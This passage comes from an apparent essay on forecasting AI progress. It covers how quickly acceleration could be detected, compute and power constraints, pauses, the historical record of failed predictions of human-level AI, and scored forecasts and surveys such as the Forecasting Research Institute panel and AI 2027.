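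They give the observer every advantage. The observer sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the original rate and knows exactly how much faster the rate would rise under acceleration. The table shows how long it takes to tell the two cases apart with a 5% chance of error, if capability doubles about every 4.5 months at the start:

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait in months | Average time left before the explosion, in months |
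|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twofold | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Small improvements arrive often, so the luck in their timing averages out and an observer can recognise acceleration when the pace is only about two-thirds faster than at the start. If each improvement doubles capability, a few short gaps between improvements could easily be luck, and the pace has risen more than tenfold by the time the ninth arrives.

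For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

$$n \approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3},$$

where $\ell$ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. Making each improvement one-eighth as large therefore requires four times as many. Since they also arrive about eight times as often, the observer reaches a decision in roughly half the time.

A real observer would need longer because they would not know the original rate. Li and colleagues' analysis suggests, without a full proof, that this raises the number of improvements needed by about 59%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. People outside a laboratory see only its published models, which are a coarser record of the same improvements and so cannot beat the limits in the table. Other kinds of information, such as staff time, compute and experiments, might beat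 them, which is a good reason to let evaluators examine these, as METR did at Anthropic.

Li and colleagues describe the months in the table as illustrations, not forecasts. The dates depend heavily on the returns to research, $r$. For one plausible range of values, they find a 74% chance that $r$ exceeds 1, in which case an explosion eventually happens. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. In their model, a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research would rule out infinite growth, though progress could still become extremely fast.

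### When compute grows more slowly

A forecaster can predict the causes of a trend instead of extending the trend itself, but this is not automatically more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts of technology costs based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which should be closer to the cause of falling costs. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction. Knowing a cause helps most when there is good reason to expect it to change.

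Compute may be such a case. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. On these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of the horizon. If the model also includes human researchers, the horizon's growth rate would fall only slightly less, by about 45%.

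Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the compute varies. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, with some flattening for the largest models. They admit that two families are limited evidence.

OpenAI's own projections, as reported in 2025, had its compute growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Later milestones are delayed more. If the horizon's growth rate halves two years from now, a milestone that the old trend puts four years away arrives two years late, and one that was six years away arrives four years late. If the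 flattening in the largest models is real, the delays are even longer.

Two later developments make these delays less certain. At a 4-month doubling time, the one-month horizon arrives in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. METR also found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, which is inconsistent with strict proportionality unless compute for experiments had grown much faster. Whitfill and colleagues' model also assumes that labour never limits progress, which rules out a software-only explosion. Its projections therefore depend on compute being the bottleneck and can't be used to test whether it is.

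### Money, chips and power

Compute can keep growing quickly only if money, chips and electricity keep up. Money could soon become a problem. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute this year and wants four times as much compute every year, while each dollar buys 1.4 times as much as the year before. Its spending would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year, reaching about $230 billion in three years. AI revenue might grow fast enough to pay for this for a while, but no company can nearly triple its spending every year for long. Ge and colleagues think the cost of scaling had already caused progress in base models to plateau before reasoning became the main source of progress.

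Electricity can also limit the growth of compute. If a company can double its power supply every year and each year's chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy, its compute can grow at most 2.8-fold a year, however much it is willing to pay. Power plants and data centres also take time to build, so companies have to commit to the next few years of growth long before they know what the models will earn. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that lengthening lead times will slow the growth of compute. If so, the slowdown would appear in construction plans some time before it appeared in the models' scores.

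### Deliberate pauses

People can also decide to slow AI development. Nguyen and Fithian write that this prospect had become front-page news in the United States by the summer of 2026, and that METR's chart had already helped motivate advocates of a slowdown, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. A forecast of fast AI progress can therefore help prevent that progress, a complication that forecasts of solar prices don't have.

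How much a pause changes the trend depends on what stops. If a laboratory stops all research for three months and then resumes at the old pace, every later milestone arrives three months late. If it stops only its largest training runs, researchers can keep testing ideas in small models and may recover much of the lost progress with the next large model. If it delays only the release, the public trend slows while the laboratory's own progress continues.

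A pause can therefore mislead anyone who fits a line to the published results. Suppose the horizon normally doubles every 4 months, and a three-month pause leaves nine months of progress in one year. The doubling time for that year appears to be 5.3 months. If the laboratory makes up the lost three months of progress the following year, the doubling time for that year appears to be 3.2 months. The chart shows a slowdown and then a sharp acceleration, although the horizon still doubled every 4 months on average over the two years. To interpret the chart correctly, a forecaster would need to know when each model finished training, what work continued during the pause and when the laboratory resumed the rest.

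## The record of predictions that human-level AI was near

A trend line can't give a date for human-level AI unless someone first decides where on the line human level lies. Many sceptics instead use earlier predictions that such AI was near as a reference class. Researchers who have collected these predictions agree that the early optimists were badly wrong. It is less clear how common such errors were, or how much they tell us about present forecasts.

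### The database of 95 predictions

Most statistics on these predictions come from one database. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that they could be compared. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey. When a prediction covered only partial or superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged. He had to interpret some statements, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline or a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away.

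The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which fits the old joke that it is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

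It can be reasonable to keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away. If someone thinks each year has a 3.4% chance of bringing it, the median wait is 20 years, and after a decade without it, the median wait is still 20 years. But they would need to justify keeping the 3.4% estimate after several decades without human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, which would suggest that expertise adds nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had made their predictions, and the label "expert authority" meant roughly that they relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. The analysis had treated it as a list of experts, so several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala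 (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictors' occupations, separating researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
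|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions clearly differ, though Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. The difference doesn't show which group knows more, since people who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it. The cluster of predictions also looks weaker here than in the original analysis. The range from 10 to 25 years contains 36% of predictions, the same share that the original analysis found in the narrower range from 16 to 25.

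### Which biases the data support

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, cleaned the database by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions, leaving 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people's age had almost no correlation (−0.017) with their predicted wait for AI, which is further evidence against the theory that people tend to predict AI will arrive shortly before they die.

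The data give more support to two other biases. One is that optimists are more likely to enter the field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The other is that people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. Dates given in surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, although individual comparisons ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later.

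AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the preference for publishing early dates makes the median prediction less than a decade earlier, and that relying on especially optimistic groups makes it about two decades earlier. A published forecast of 2040 from an enthusiast might therefore correspond to one in the 2060s from a less selected group. This correction is more useful than assuming that such predictions always fail, because it is a specific number that someone could check against new surveys.

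The earliest predictions were more optimistic than later ones. All six made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for all the predictions. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 64. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that a larger early survey doesn't show the same optimism. The most optimistic researchers of the time may have been more likely to publish predictions.

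### Five famous cases

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known arguments about AI. The first is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves. They knew as much about computers as anyone, and their plan was detailed and sensible. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the organisers' prediction would have seemed the most reliable available at the time, but was wildly wrong.

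The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing when he criticized AI research in 1965. He predicted that the field's optimism would fade, and gave good reasons, including the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. His forecast was better than those of the Dartmouth group, who had stronger credentials. But he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and they have since passed the limits he had in mind.

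Kurzweil offers a better test because he made many predictions with dates. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues find this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil scored himself much higher, at 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another.

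Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that assessors rated 24% of them true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. The failed predictions included phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and virtual touch that felt real. The fall from 42% to 24% is what one would expect if errors grow the further ahead one predicts, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's technology forecasts, though the second set of predictions may also have been bolder.

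The remaining two cases are John Searle's Chinese room, an argument that a computer following rules doesn't understand anything, and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives an AI might develop. Neither gives a date, so they provide little evidence about timing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from all five cases that every predictor was overconfident and that explicit models did better than intuition. Five hand-picked cases can't establish that explicit models do better, although Kurzweil's record is consistent with it.

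### How often the field overpromised

In a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of AI and tracked down the original predictions. He found one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which prominent researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. This differs from the common description of AI's history as one wave of hype after another.

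A second boom came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Some of them made money, and one saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The database contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computer power instead of the success of expert systems. Senior researchers also warned against hype, and introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, close to the peak of the boom.

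If Muehlhauser is right, sceptics can point to one clear case of widespread overoptimism about human-level AI, in which several people made related mistakes. That is much weaker evidence than a series of independent failures would be.

Even in that first period, many experts doubted that human-level AI was near. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked Marvin Minsky how long he would have to wait for the abilities Minsky was betting on, and whether he would live to see them. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser guesses that 40 hours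 of study at the time would have led him to agree with Shannon, but he admits he can't set aside what he knows now.

### Four predictions and what went wrong

Simon and Newell published the most famous of the early forecasts in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Simon had presented as a talk on 14 November 1957. They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics admired, and most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

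IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. They also predicted that psychologists would come to write their theories as programs, but most never did.

Simon and Newell based their predictions on recent results and the speed of research, without a series of measurements to extrapolate from. By their own account, the results were very few. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A, another could find proofs in logic, and a third played reasonable draughts.

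According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could do very little besides play chess. A forecaster who shared the researchers' belief would have been wrong about general intelligence even after predicting the year of the chess victory correctly.

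Minsky may never have made his best-known prediction. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Muehlhauser found good reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and another researcher the reporter had interviewed said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was ready to explore the Moon.

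But Minsky did write in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong about the date, though by less than the *Life* quotation would imply. He also badly underestimated the computing power required. In 1961 he thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

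Simon did say in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the statement, because Simon also expected humans to keep an advantage in many jobs. That expectation softens his forecast about employment more than his forecast about capability. He argued that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, which could happen even if machines were able to do every job.

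Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. By 2021, AI systems had matched radiologists in published tests on some narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer on screening images, but hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton was partly right about the capability but wrong about adoption. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and a model that reads one kind of image well does none of this work.

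Also in 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Tesla did not make the drive by then because the technology wasn't capable of it. Regulation and reluctant customers can't explain the failure, since Musk had promised only a demonstration. In 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona. This was a real advance, but the service was limited to a small area that Waymo had already mapped, which made the problem much easier than driving across a continent.

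Only Simon and Newell's predictions and Minsky's came from AI's founding period, and neither Hinton nor Musk was predicting human-level AI. Simon and Newell were wrong about chess and psychology, Minsky about general intelligence, Hinton about hospital staffing, and Musk about cars. A critic who counts all four as failed AI predictions is combining different kinds of errors. The errors about adoption matter least for the pace of progress, because AI can improve quickly even if hospitals are slow to adopt it.

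### Why the record was bound to look like this

Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed is false. Suppose ten forecasters give dates at five-year intervals from 2005 to 2050, and human-level AI arrives in 2032. At the end of 2031, the six forecasters whose dates have passed were all wrong. A critic could truthfully say then that nobody had predicted the event correctly, a few months before it happened. The forecaster who said 2030 missed by only two years, but the critic counts that prediction as much a failure as the one for 2005.

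In terms of probability, let $T$ be the year in which human-level AI arrives. For any $T$ still in the future,

$$\Pr(\text{every expired prediction failed} \mid T) = 1.$$

Predictions that human-level AI would arrive before now were certain to fail whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130, so their failure can't help anyone choose between those dates. The failures follow from the fact that human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, which everyone in the debate already knows.

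The waiting time itself does carry some information. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the yearly chance of an event, puts the probability of its happening in the next $m$ years, after $n$ years without it, at

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

Assuming that no system yet counts as human-level, 70 years have passed without human-level AI since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance that it will arrive in the next ten years. Counting from 2012, when deep learning began its rise, the chance is 10/25, or 40%. The rule doesn't determine which starting point is right. Both results would also be the same if nobody had ever made a prediction about AI, so the little evidence here comes from the length of the wait, not from forecasters' mistakes.

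The failure rate also depends on which predictions are counted. When Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 dated predictions in the database, fifteen had expired, and all fifteen had failed. That is 100% of the expired predictions but 16% of all the dated ones. The first figure had to be 100% because human-level AI had not arrived. The second is low because most of the predictions were recent and had not had time to fail, and it will keep rising until human-level AI arrives.

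If no human-level AI existed by 2022, roughly three-fifths of the respondents to the 1972 survey were wrong. The other two-fifths were right, but they had said only that it would take more than fifty years, a forecast that few people would remember or quote. Such forecasts are less common among published predictions, partly because a cautious scientist has little reason to write one down.

The database also draws heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the cleaned version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. He suspects that searchers with different social connections would have found quite different forecasts. A list of failed predictions can also include several by the same person, which are hardly independent evidence. For example,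 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems around 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

### Less confidence and wider intervals

The old forecasts show how sure people were. In 1959, Good guessed that if a really useful artificial brain came within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. Even if today's language models count as really useful artificial brains, they arrived more than 60 years after his guess, over three times his central estimate. He sensibly allowed that it might take more than a century, but his range for arrival within a century was far too narrow.

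Armstrong and Sotala explain why this kind of forecast goes wrong. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level AI makes one forecast about a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades for the result. Progress that takes only work and money is also easier to predict than progress that needs a new idea. Forecasters who extend a trend in computing power to the level of the human brain assume that no new idea will be necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many of them never argued for this assumption.

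Current forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive resemble the old predictions more than current forecasts of the pace of progress do, because a forecast of next year's ECI can soon be checked. Someone who predicts when AI will match people at everything still has to judge which abilities are missing and whether current methods can supply them. High scores in mathematics and programming could mislead that forecaster, much as chess misled the early researchers.

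The record therefore supports wider intervals more clearly than it supports later dates. If a forecaster in 2026 expects human-level AI in 14 years, Good's factor of one and a half gives a range of 2035 to 2047, and a factor of three gives 2031 to 2068. Most of the added years are late ones, as the early optimists' failures would suggest. But the wider range is also right to start four years sooner, because some AI forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress.

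## Recent forecasts that were scored, and what forecasters expect now

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast AI progress a few months or years ahead and then scored their forecasts. Because these forecasts have dates, numbers and rules for deciding who was right, they test how well people judge the pace of progress, which the old predictions of human-level AI could not do.

### Steinhardt's contest

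In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. These are the results for June 2022:

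| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The forecasters had also given a 90% confidence range for each result. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside their ranges. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more only about 5% of the time.

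The large error on MATH depended on the closing date. The model Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the same forecast would have been about 6 points too high. The longer-range forecast is better evidence that people underestimated progress, because the forecasters expected 52% in June 2025 and Minerva nearly reached that three years early.

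Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored forecasts for the second year, including his own. The best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his predicted range, and the best MMLU score was well within his range for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt also checked the reasons he had published in advance. He had named most of the causes of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that newer models would train on more data. Getting most of the causes right is better evidence of skill than two accurate forecasts alone, though the evidence covers only one forecaster and two benchmarks.

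### The 2022 tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

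| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the experts' probability scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' scores 0.95, both much worse than an answer of 50%.

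Better language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying the four probabilities as if the outcomes were independent makes what happened about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which exaggerates the gap between the groups. Steinhardt attributes part of the mistake to the superforecasters apparently not expecting a result like Minerva. Their initial forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. The experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

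Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

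Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did considerably better, but even it showed no sign of beating trend extension. This is some of the best direct evidence for extrapolating over a few years, but it is seriously limited because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and the simple rules are hard to beat on those.

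We can learn much less from the tournament about the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. People who did well on the short-range questions had no consistent view of the long-range risks. The next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

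### Closer forecasts, and new misses

By the time people forecast 2025, they had seen several years of surprises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the results on five benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
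| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents expected very large gains, and these mostly occurred, so forecasters did not keep underestimating progress as they had in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus from 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was.

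Progress again outran some informed forecasts in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast for the 50% time horizon that METR's Ajeya Cotra published in mid-January already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later concluded that this prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

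The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry professionals and superforecasters. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, it asked how long the horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. At least four-fifths of the rise that the median expert and superforecaster had expected over eight months had happened within three weeks. The size of their error depends on the value at the end of December, but further growth of about 13% would exceed both medians.

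The panel's answers also imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months, the same as the trend since 2019. But the median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of 8 hours until 2030, which implies that each later doubling would take roughly two and a half to three years. (The medians come from separate questions and may not reflect any single expert's views.) Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which summarized an earlier wave, had already said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

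### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year. The scenario was not the group's central forecast. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median had moved to 2028 during the writing, and other members' medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a four-in-five chance that events go more slowly.

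In early 2026, the group compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The 65% depends on what the group averaged. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was generous. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was 17% of what the scenario predicted, and the higher average came mainly from benchmark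 scores and data-centre construction. The group replied that AI companies' revenue, which was 80% of the prediction when it did the grading, had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

The objection was good at the time, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. METR's November finding at Anthropic matters more than the earlier grade for the same reason. The group now calculates that the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can look much too fast after eight months and slightly too slow after nineteen, although the later judgement rests on an uncertain estimate from one company.

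In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, citing its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical from the start. The date has not quite passed, but the prediction looks too early, because in October 2026 Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of model training. Mathematics may be an exception. Mother Jones reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field.

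### How a survey shapes its answers

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, so most people consult surveys. The organisers choose respondents, describe a milestone, ask when it will happen, and usually report the median answer. Each of these choices can change the result by decades.

Forecasts depend most on how the milestone is described. AI Impacts surveyed several thousand AI researchers in 2023, and their median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. As Sarma and colleagues explain, full automation requires companies to adopt the machines as well as build them, which could account for some delay, but it seems unlikely that most respondents had a 69-year delay in mind. The median dates had also moved since the previous survey a year earlier, by 13 years for the first milestone and 48 for the second.

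The form of the question has a smaller effect. Organisers can ask how likely something is by a given year, or in what year it will reach a given probability. Someone might put the chance at 20% by 2040 but, when asked the other way, say it reaches 20% in 2055. Such differences in wording shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) takes this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the question.

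Survey reports can also present forecasts of opinions as forecasts of events. In early survey waves, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 60% will choose moderate progress and 40% rapid. This forecaster is sure that most of the panel will call progress moderate, so the 40% is not the probability of rapid progress. The institute had described such answers as probabilities but corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

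Headlines often drop a condition from the date. In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to report that experts expect AGI by 2050, but multiplying by 80% leaves only a 40% chance by then. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

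### METR's question about a threefold speed-up

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about whether AI progress will accelerate, whereas most surveys are about when AI will reach some level of ability. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that, at some point before 2029, AI progress would be at least three times as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024.

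They measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. If a new model uses twice the computation of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in those six years.

This is much harder to reach than it may sound. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold in six years. Growing three times as fast would mean a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. A respondent who instead tripled the yearly multiple to thirtyfold would be answering a far easier question. The deadline adds to the difficulty, because the two years must end before 2029 and so must begin by the end of 2026. If progress ran at twice the old rate throughout 2027, it would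 have to run at four times the old rate in 2028.

The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a faster build-up of physical computing power was unlikely and that acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training. When METR asked them to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters' uncertainty was largely about whether AI would become that capable. The experts' median barely changed, perhaps because they already expected such systems or because they thought other obstacles would remain.

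The two groups agreed much less about what a threefold speed-up would do to the world. METR asked about extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap did not close when forecasters assumed that the speed-up happened. One reason, based on their written explanations, is that experts generally took such a speed-up to imply AGI while superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups were partly judging different events.

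With eight experts, one person can also change the result a lot. If their answers were 1, 2, 5, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 80%, the median would be 20%. Replacing the person who said 80% with someone who said 2% would lower the median to 10%. METR calls its results suggestive and warns that some of the group figures are fragile, because respondents disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

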